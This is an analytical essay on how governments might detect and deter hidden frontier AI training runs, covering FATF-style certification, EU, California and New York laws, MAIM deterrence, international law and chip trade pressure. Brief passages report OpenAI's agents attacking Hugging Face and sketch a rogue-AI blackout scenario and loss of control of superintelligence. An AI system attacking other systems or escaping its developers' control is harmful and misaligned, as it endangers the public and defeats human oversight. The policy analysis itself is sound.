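Collin, Cook and Soramäki tried to measure the damage in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* by counting cross-border payments between 2004 and 2014 on SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use. Grey-listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. The study found only limited evidence of an effect on trade.

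Kida and Paetzold studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. They used the lasso, a machine-learning method, to select which of the many other influences on capital flows to control for. In a simpler before-and-after comparison, inflows fell sharply at the time of listing and then recovered. Some of the money may have moved to informal channels, but not enough to explain the whole fall.

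Lagarda and Verastegui found a much smaller effect in 86 countries, of which 45 had been grey-listed. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. Comparing flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions, they found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. When a country came off the list, it regained only 40–70% of what it had lost. Their estimates differ from the earlier study's partly because they tried to isolate the effect of the listing itself from what investors had already learned during the review.

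Other researchers doubt that the lists work through markets at all. A study of 38 tax havens, summarised by Kida and Paetzold, found little systematic effect on bank flows. *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) re-ran models that had seemed to confirm the market explanation. A later version of the work showed that the estimates depend heavily on which countries and listings are included. The payment data make it hard to believe that listing has no effect, but its cost to a country is still quite uncertain, and 7.6% of GDP looks like the high end.

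For AI, it matters more whether listed governments start doing their job, which none of these estimates measures. Lagarda and Verastegui say that theirs measure pressure on a country, not any reduction in money laundering. They also cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, in which they pass the laws reviewers want to see but change little in practice. For this reason, FATF's latest round of reviews, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on results. An AI organisation would face the same problem, because a government could adopt a model licensing law and then appoint a regulator who never asks what is running in the country's largest data centre.

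The process is also slow. The minimum times in a FATF review add up to more than a year, while a training run may last three months. Getting off the grey list takes longer still. Of the four African countries that left it in October 2025, Burkina Faso had been on it since 2021, Mozambique since 2022, and Nigeria and South Africa since 2023, according to Vixio's *African Nations’ Removal From FATF Grey List Offers Boost To Region*. Trager points out that FATF can write rules quickly, as it did within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Judging whether countries follow them takes longer. Certification could punish a government for years of poor supervision, but the national regulator would have to stop any particular run.

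### What a company that hides a run faces today

National regulators so far have modest powers. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each set a training threshold and back it with fines.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Duty to report the run itself | Yes, within two weeks | No | No |
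| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

EU law comes closest to a ban on covert training runs. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large runs well ahead, so the notice should normally arrive before training ends. The Commission can demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, restrict it or take it off the market. It can also fine a developer that breaks the rules deliberately or negligently. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would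 mainly delay other parts of the Act, and would not change this threshold or the fine.

However, the Act applies to developers who put a model on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. It could therefore miss a secret model used only in-house, as could the declaration that Norway and Finland launched in September.

California's SB 53 covers internal use of models better but does not require developers to report training runs. It applies to anyone who has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on developers that earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. A company hiding a run would probably break the law by leaving the model out of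 those summaries or by making false statements about its risks. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers.

New York's law started out tougher. In June 2025 the legislature passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version cut both maximum fines by at least 90%. The amended law creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

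There has been little enforcement so far. New York's law takes effect next month, and the Commission has had the power to fine model developers for four months. In California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The group could make its case by comparing two public documents, which it could not do for a model that nobody outside the company knew about.

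A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 70 million hours on H100 chips running at 40% of top speed. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing bill is $140 million, not counting salaries or failed experiments. California's largest fine for a single violation would add 0.7% to that bill, and New York's fine for a repeat violation would add 2.1%. A prosecutor might find several violations in one hidden run, but it would take 140 at California's maximum to equal the computing bill.

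The European fine depends on the company's size. One with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, more than four times the cost of the run. A start-up with almost no revenue would face at most €15 million, roughly a tenth of the cost. If a penalty is only 9% likely, as in the earlier example of good detection and weak follow-through, the large company's expected fine is €54 million in Europe and $90,000 in California.

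The size of these fines may not matter much at present, because honest companies have little to gain by hiding. Declaring a run to the Commission means paperwork and some unwelcome questions, but the run can go ahead. Even a modest fine could be enough to make a company with European customers declare its runs. Such a fine would not deter a company that expected a model to be worth billions and thought the authorities would stop the run. Spielkamp wanted executives to face prison for undeclared runs, but none of the three laws threatens this. American regulators have, however, occasionally made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data.

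The US federal government has shown that it can act much faster than any of these laws would. In June, it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a report that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The government based the order on export controls, which Congress had not written for this purpose.

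*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the White House also pressed OpenAI to limit its next release, and that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent and less stable than a statute. Informal regulation would also be hard to certify, because a foreign reviewer can read a law but cannot predict which companies the White House will pressure.

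### Proposals for a power to block training

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would put such a power into law, though he does not want a general pause. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries and, eventually, global coordination. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and host the evaluators, and would let the government block training that it considered too risky. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

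According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee, a former president of the South Korean science university KAIST, had already made a similar point about calls for restraint in general. He accepts that fears about AI are genuine but thinks market leaders may also be protecting their position, since rules that raise barriers before latecomers catch up favour whoever is ahead.

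Sacks's charge has some merit, because hosting a team of evaluators would cost Anthropic a trivial share of its budget and might cost a new competitor a painful one. But a revenue threshold like California's would exempt most newcomers, and a power to block training would affect the leading companies first because they do the largest runs. Sacks also questions Amodei's motives, but Amodei could be acting in Anthropic's interest and still be right that somebody should be able to stop a dangerous run.

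A power to block training runs would, however, give companies more reason to hide them. A company that declared a run could lose the whole project, and fines meant for missing paperwork would be trivial by comparison. A legislature that adopted Amodei's proposal would therefore need much heavier penalties than California's. The resident evaluators would also help, because a company would struggle to keep thousands of chips busy for months in its own data centres without the evaluators noticing.

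Others would give the job to different institutions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new federal agency with its own experts. An international reviewer might accept either, because the certification scheme leaves such choices to each country. But it would have good reason to ask whether an industry-run authority would expose one of its leading members.

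### When the government itself is hiding the run

This approach does not cover secret government projects, because a government will not fine itself. The 2023 scheme excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expected the serious risks to appear first in the private sector and thought military limits would take much longer to negotiate. The EU AI Act also exempts military and national security uses, and California has no authority over the Pentagon.

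Other countries could in principle withdraw certification from a government they caught breaking the rules, but FATF's record suggests that they would hesitate if that government were powerful. In 2016 FATF's reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible rating on the transparency of company ownership, but the country never went on the grey list. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, which shows that a bad review can have some influence even without a listing. In 2025, however, the Treasury exempted American companies from that law. FATF suspended Russia's membership a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but it did not blacklist Russia over the next two years, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

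Trager's plan would make this even harder. The United States and China own more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, and he would give both permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. He insists that neither would be exempt from the rules. But unless the country under review had to abstain, either could block a finding against itself, just as it could veto an inspection under MIRI's draft.

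He thinks the United States and China might still join, especially if their trading partners did. President Trump said in November that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on joint safeguards, and membership would make it easier for both countries to sell their technology abroad. If they stayed out, their companies would still have to meet the standards to keep customers in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a related commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil to join with the EU in requiring independent audits and pre-release testing for access to their markets.

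*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, questions whether outsiders have this much power. After the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year, and the state put large sums into domestic alternatives. A large country can find ways around a trade restriction, though making chips for a phone is much easier than supplying tens of thousands of AI processors that work together. Trade pressure would probably slow a determined government and raise its costs. The effect would be much greater on a smaller country that had to import all its chips.

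The approach seems most useful where a government is protecting a company and has no project of its own. Ministers reluctant to investigate a national champion might change their minds if every other exporter in the country stood to suffer, as Mexico's airlines did. Trager concedes that dealing with secret state programmes would also require chip tracking and on-site inspections. He hopes the new body and its register of computing power would prepare for these measures and for a later treaty-based organisation. The American and Chinese governments would then have to accept the inspectors he left out of the initial plan to make it easier to adopt.

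## The case for leaving enforcement to rival states

Under both MIRI's draft and Trager's plan, governments must agree on rules before anyone can enforce them. Other writers expect the great powers to police each other whether or not they sign an agreement. A government that saw its rival about to gain a decisive lead in AI would have strong reasons to interfere and would be unlikely to wait for a vote in an international body. Some of these writers want to make the threat of interference predictable enough to deter. Others want Washington to prepare trade pressure that could bring about a deal and keep it in force.

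Without a treaty, a state that hides a training run breaks no promise, so on this view the run matters only if a rival discovers it and feels threatened.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the best-known version of this case in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They argue that the great powers are already close to a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because neither would survive the retaliation.

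Supporters of leaving enforcement to rival states reason that a state with sole control of a superintelligence might invent weapons that could disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure those rivals. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that the system was for peaceful use. The state might also lose control of the superintelligence, which would threaten its allies as well as its enemies. Either way, other governments would rather wreck the project than let it finish.

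Rival states also have the means of enforcement. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and too hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the best chips come through a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow its project.

The paper's main target for deterrence is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human researchers. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close. This trigger is much narrower than MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A rival might ignore a secret training run a hundred times larger than MIRI's limit if it looked like ordinary product development.

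An alarmed government would start with espionage, which it probably conducts already. It could then covertly degrade a training run, and after that launch open cyberattacks on the project. Physical attacks on data centres come next, and the last step is a wider conflict that threatens things unrelated to AI. Each step is meant to warn the other side that worse may follow and give it a chance to stop.

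Proponents think this standoff could be stable if governments told each other what they would attack and how they might escalate, built data centres away from cities so that a strike killed fewer people, and accepted some form of inspection. They would also have to avoid hardening their projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* concludes that anyone who prefers such a standoff to an American race for superintelligence should not want AI projects to have the highest level of cybersecurity. The drawback is that a data centre open to Chinese or American spies may also be open to other thieves.

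Hendrycks and his co-authors are open to treaties. They expect mutual vulnerability to push governments towards inspections, because states "are not going to rush to implement verification mechanisms without a strong cause", as Hendrycks and Khoja write. In their approach the threat of force may lead to an agreement, whereas MIRI's plan starts with an agreement that authorises force.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

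A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim knows roughly when to respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no such moment. A company can automate a little more of its research each month, and no single month's increase looks like a reason to attack another country.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the idea against seven conditions for deterrence. There must be a red line that the rival has to cross before it can do what the deterring state wants to prevent, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and explain it. That state also needs the ability and the will to carry out its threat. The damage must matter to the rival and outweigh what it hopes to gain. MIRI finds the red lines the weakest of these conditions. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do, and they can make it considerably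 more capable after training, so a foreign government relying on spies would know even less.

MIRI also finds the strategy circular. A state threatens sabotage to make its rival accept inspections, but it needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening assets unconnected with dangerous AI, but that looks much more like blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact thresholds. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Courts enforce vague words like "reasonable" every day. If a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, as in most projections, rivals would have time to talk and then act.

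The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. A blackout across half a country is obvious to everyone, even if the threat was vague beforehand, whereas a company automates its research gradually and in private. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes deterrence's dependence on seeing a rival's progress its main objection.

Sabotage may also only delay training. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. If an attack disabled 11% of the chips in a large cluster and the rest kept working normally, a 90-day training run would take about 101 days. A real attack might cause a longer delay, since a few failed parts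 can stall a whole cluster. But in the war games MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued more slowly.

A government that has only sabotage to fear has little reason to stop its AI programme voluntarily. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the RAND think tank, argue that stopping leaves a state about as badly off as being attacked, since it loses the programme either way. Suppose sabotage succeeds nine times in ten and the programme needs another $20 billion. Carrying on then has a positive expected value if success is worth more than $200 billion, and a government that expected success to let it dominate the world would value it at far more. To deter that government, rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the programme.

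Sabotage risks escalation. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might decide that living with American superintelligence is less risky than sabotaging it, and then their threat of sabotage would not be credible. Washington could encourage that conclusion by fortifying its data centres and promising massive retaliation.

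Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would cause this danger anyway. A country such as Russia, with a weak AI industry and little hope of catching up, might choose preventive war if it could not disrupt the leaders. A known ladder of smaller steps gives it an alternative. They also argue that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because a rival that has to defend itself has less to spend on research, and that a rival reveals its intentions if it fortifies its sites and refuses to talk.

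This reply is strong if governments would attack anyway. If they would not, a doctrine that presents sabotage as normal could cause conflicts. So far, Washington and Beijing have quarreled publicly over chips, tariffs and the copying of models, which is some evidence that neither government yet sees the other's AI projects as a threat to its survival.

Delaney estimated the odds that the theory holds, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost powerless if only America had superintelligence. Given that, he puts the chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war at another 60%. The chance of all three is about 25%. The inputs are one analyst's guesses, but they illustrate that several fairly likely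 steps can be unlikely to all happen. If they did, Delaney thinks the delay could last much longer than six months, but without good verification a country might still try to build superintelligence in secret.

### The law on striking first

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. A state may use force if the Security Council authorises it, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto the authorisation. Without authorisation, a state has to rely on Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

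Because training a model is not an armed attack, a government that bombed a data centre would have to claim that it was defending itself against a future attack. Many states and lawyers reject such claims altogether. Those who accept them usually require the attack to be imminent. The classic test comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

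A half-finished training run fails that test. Its owner would still have to complete the model, use it to develop weapons and decide to attack. The Security Council similarly condemned Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, in a unanimous vote that year. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that Article 51 does not let states use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond its strict limits.

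Some lawyers read imminence more loosely. Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that governments should also consider how likely and how severe an attack would be, and whether they would get another chance to prevent it. This strengthens the would-be saboteur's argument, because a strike on the data centre achieves little once somebody has copied the weights. The last chance to prevent an attack may therefore come well before it. But the saboteur would still need evidence that a rival was going to attack, not just that it could.

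Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance can be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage a proportionate defence. They expect norms to change as officials grasp the stakes. That may well happen, but it is a prediction about future law. States have built overwhelming arsenals before without giving their neighbours a legal right to attack.

The fear that a developer will lose control of its AI fits self-defence even less well, because no state is planning an attack. International law has a separate plea of necessity for a "grave and imminent peril", but this plea cannot excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among them.

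Many governments treat a cyber operation as force when its effects resemble those of a physical attack. Covert sabotage that destroyed thousands of chips would probably qualify, but spoiling a training run without breaking anything might not. Spoiling the run could still violate the target's sovereignty. A state could defend it as a countermeasure only if the target had first broken an obligation owed to that state, and without a treaty on AI training there may be no such obligation. A state that claimed self-defence would also have difficulty keeping the sabotage secret, because Article 51 requires states to report such acts to the Security Council immediately.

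The threat alone can also be unlawful. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that if a particular use of force would be illegal, so would a declared readiness to use it. A government that publicly promised to bomb any intelligence recursion could therefore violate international law even if it never attacked.

A treaty could improve the legal position, although lawyers disagree about how far. A state can lawfully invite foreign forces onto its territory, and a few treaties appear to give permission in advance. Under a 1960 treaty, Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom each reserved the right to take "action" to preserve the constitutional order of Cyprus. Turkey relied on this treaty when it invaded in 1974, but Cyprus denied that the treaty authorised force. The African Union's founding act, adopted in 2000, lets the organisation intervene in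 a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity.

Supporters of advance consent say that force a state has agreed to is not used against it. Opponents reply that a government that objects just before an attack has withdrawn its consent. They add that the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties, and that no treaty can set aside a fundamental rule. This dispute would arise over MIRI's Protective Actions whenever the target was a member, and consent could not justify them against a country that had never joined.

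Advance consent to milder measures is much less controversial. States could agree that inspectors may disable chips after a violation, or that a manufacturer may stop renewing the licences the chips need to run. Either measure would achieve much of what sabotage is meant to achieve, with far less legal risk.

### Preparing for an emergency deal

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, doubt that a treaty will come in time. In 2024 they published the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government. Their recent report, *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*, is based on interviews with leading negotiators. Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Liron Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it.

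Jeremie Harris and his brother expect a deadly accident to change the politics. In one scenario, a rogue AI leaves 93 million people without power for a month and two million die. Trump then meets Xi and has to make sure that China stops too. The brothers want the United States to have its enforcement tools ready by then. Jeremie Harris says the most important gap is that nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped.

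Shapira asked him whether governments should prepare bombs for rogue data centres, and he replied that certain things "don't have to be said". By contrast, MIRI would write the threat into a treaty, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to discuss it openly.

The Senate is a weaker obstacle than this argument implies. American presidents make most international agreements without a two-thirds vote, and Trump said last month that he and Xi had already agreed on joint safeguards. But a president can easily drop such an agreement, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. It would need more than a signature to last, which supports the Harrises' advice about tools. Their pessimism may not extend to every form of agreement. In July, Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* had taken Harris's position as a sign that China hawks who understood the technology would come to favour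 treaties and other deals with Beijing.

There is good evidence that it would be difficult to get China to sign. China has repeatedly refused to join nuclear arms control with the United States and Russia, according to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026). Seth Center, who led the American side in the 2024 AI talks, told WVIA in *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese delegation "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". That is one side's account, and he added that Chinese researchers and leaders have since come to take the risks more seriously.

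The idea that leaders need a fright before they cooperate also has some historical support. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes, American and Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within a year the two countries had set up a hotline and banned some nuclear tests. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks that agreement on concrete steps "might also need some accident or crisis", according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*.

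The test ban helps explain why the brothers worry about verification. Diplomats had been working on the subject since 1958, so they had something to sign when the politics changed. The 1963 treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside. It left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections. An emergency AI deal would probably also cover only what each side could already check.

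### Throttling the chip supply

Restricting trade lets a state apply pressure without the legal and military risks of a strike. A state may generally refuse to sell its technology to another unless it has promised otherwise in a trade agreement, and those agreements usually contain exceptions for national security.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose using this pressure to obtain a deal on pacing AI development. They argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should offer a mutual one and be prepared to throttle trade if China refuses. In an earlier Lawfare essay, they explained why China would likely be reluctant: a country that comes second could be annihilated in a war with an opponent whose AI has given it unassailable military dominance.

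Hindustan Times reports an estimate that China has about one-seventh of America's computing power. A freeze at today's levels would preserve that ratio, so Beijing would probably accept only a deal that let China catch up or held the United States back.

A chip embargo is a slow penalty. If a country has a million H100-equivalents and buys another 500,000 each year, halving its suppliers' sales would leave it with 1.25 million after a year instead of 1.5 million, or one-sixth fewer. It could still run everything it already owned, and a three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 32,000 chips, about 3% of its original stock. The cut would therefore barely affect a hidden run that was already under way. Most of the harm would come over the following years, as the country's rivals bought newer chips and its own wore out.

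A state can cut off rented chips faster, because a cloud company can lock out a customer within hours. Chinese firms rent some of America's best chips in South-East Asian data centres, NDTV reported in September. In November Washington issued a rule aimed at overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also began requiring licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. Licences suit a policy of throttling because officials can approve them faster or slower as relations change.

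However, the United States has already used up much of this threat by banning sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It still allows sales of some weaker chips. Bauerle Danzman (2026) recounts in *A Strategy of Extraction* that the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume certain sales in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue, and had approved Nvidia's more capable H200 by December. But Beijing has avoided the H200 to build up its own industry, according to NDTV, so a threat to withdraw the chip would carry little weight.

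The better offer may be to relax the existing controls. Jiang told the same outlet that China would like Washington to remove them in return for cooperation on AI. A verified deal could lift the controls in stages, with more chips for each year of compliance and fewer after a violation, so China would have something to lose by cheating. But the United States would be supplying the hardware for any later breakout, so it would need either reliable inspections or chips that stopped working without a renewed licence.

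The revenue-sharing arrangement creates a separate problem for the threat. A government that sells access for a share of the proceeds has shown that it wants the money, and Chinese officials may reasonably wonder whether it would give up that money for an AI agreement.

### China's leverage over rare earths

China can restrict trade too. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in products such as magnets, missiles and drones. During last year's trade war, Xi restricted supplies until Trump retreated from three-digit tariffs. NDTV reported that the same pressure stopped a proposed American rule that would have sanctioned many more Chinese companies. Under the truce that followed, China keeps supplying rare earths in return for lower American tariffs.

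Restricting rare earth exports does damage much faster than restricting chip exports. China tightened its export licensing for rare earths in April 2025, and in May a shortage forced Ford to stop production at a Chicago factory for a week. A chip embargo would take years to weaken an AI programme, so if both countries restricted exports, the United States could face visible shortages well before China did. The American AI industry is also exposed because its data centres depend on many Chinese components.

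Beijing has indicated that it would use this power to protect its AI companies. In July it objected mildly to new American tariffs, but promised "all necessary measures" if Washington penalised Chinese firms for copying American models, according to Semafor's *China warns US against AI sanctions*. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reported that Trump and Xi extended the truce by two months and set up a line for reporting AI incidents when they met in September. Controls on advanced chips were not on the agenda, according to The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?*.

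Goldstein and Salib's approach could still work if both governments wanted an agreement, because each could hurt the other for breaking it without firing a missile. It is much less promising as a way to force an unwilling China to sign. An American president would have to accept idle factories and missile shortages for a limit on AI, and Trump backed down last year over tariffs, which he cared about far more.

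## The case against any central international authority

The Trump administration objects on principle to an international authority over AI. Its officials argue that elected governments should make the rules for their own countries, that AI companies should supervise themselves, and that the United States and China can talk directly about any common danger. Under this approach, no outside body could demand information about a training run, and a company that hid one would answer only to its own government.

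Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that Washington rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. By "superintelligence" he meant AI in general, including today's chatbots, rather than the smarter-than-human systems that MIRI wants to ban. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", and the administration now prefers "super intelligence", or SI.

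Kratsios argued that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI on their behalf, and told the other delegations, "You should do the same for your people." The US government was already testing new models with the leading companies and had set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software flaws, so he saw no reason to pause development or build new global structures, according to Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). He also doubted that a global regulator would be competent, saying, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." A former OECD chief of staff later took up that line in IPS Journal.

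He had told the Council much the same a year earlier, when he rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The next day, the UN launched an annual meeting at which governments discuss AI safety and unequal access to the technology. The United States opposed that too, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, although the meeting has no power over training runs. In 2026, Kratsios worried that such talks would "drift towards global governance".

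His appeal to national legislators is weakened by the fact that Congress had not passed a law on frontier training. Six days after his speech, the White House asked the companies to police themselves.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* sets out its four "layers of controls and audits":

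- The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
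- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The text adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

The accord goes further than the Finnish-Norwegian declaration in one respect, because the accord's first layer covers training, while the declaration ties its demand for testing to deployment. But nobody has to tell the government that a training run is taking place. The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An executive who wanted to hide a run could leave it out of the auditor's contract. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

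Connor Martin used to be deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks. When CFIUS makes an agreement with a company to reduce such a risk, the law requires the agreement to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin applied the same test to the accord and found that it fails. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The companies use "will" only once, when they promise to meet regularly about standards.

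Martin also complains that the accord does nothing to make neglecting safety more expensive. Anthropic lost $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to its leaked share prospectus. A company in that position has strong reasons to spend any additional money on a more capable model.

Aalok Mehta, who directs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thinks the accord may have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it could treat a broken public promise as deception, Mehta said in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). The accord's closing lines support this argument, because the companies say in them that they are "committed to doing this". The FTC might well win against a company that never hired an auditor, but it would have much more trouble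 with one that hired a lenient auditor, since the accord leaves "robust internal controls" undefined, as the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky noted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The FTC would also have to learn about a hidden training run before it could act.

The administration also relies on liability. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible and said of the labs, "They can slow down anytime they want to." Liability could make companies more careful, but it mostly applies after someone is harmed, and a secret training run may not harm anyone until long after it ends.

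The White House has since set up a Super Intelligence Force to put the accord into practice. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). This resembles Demis Hassabis's idea of copying FINRA, the brokers' regulator. But FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, and an AI version would need similar powers to meet Martin's objection.

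### The channel between Washington and Beijing

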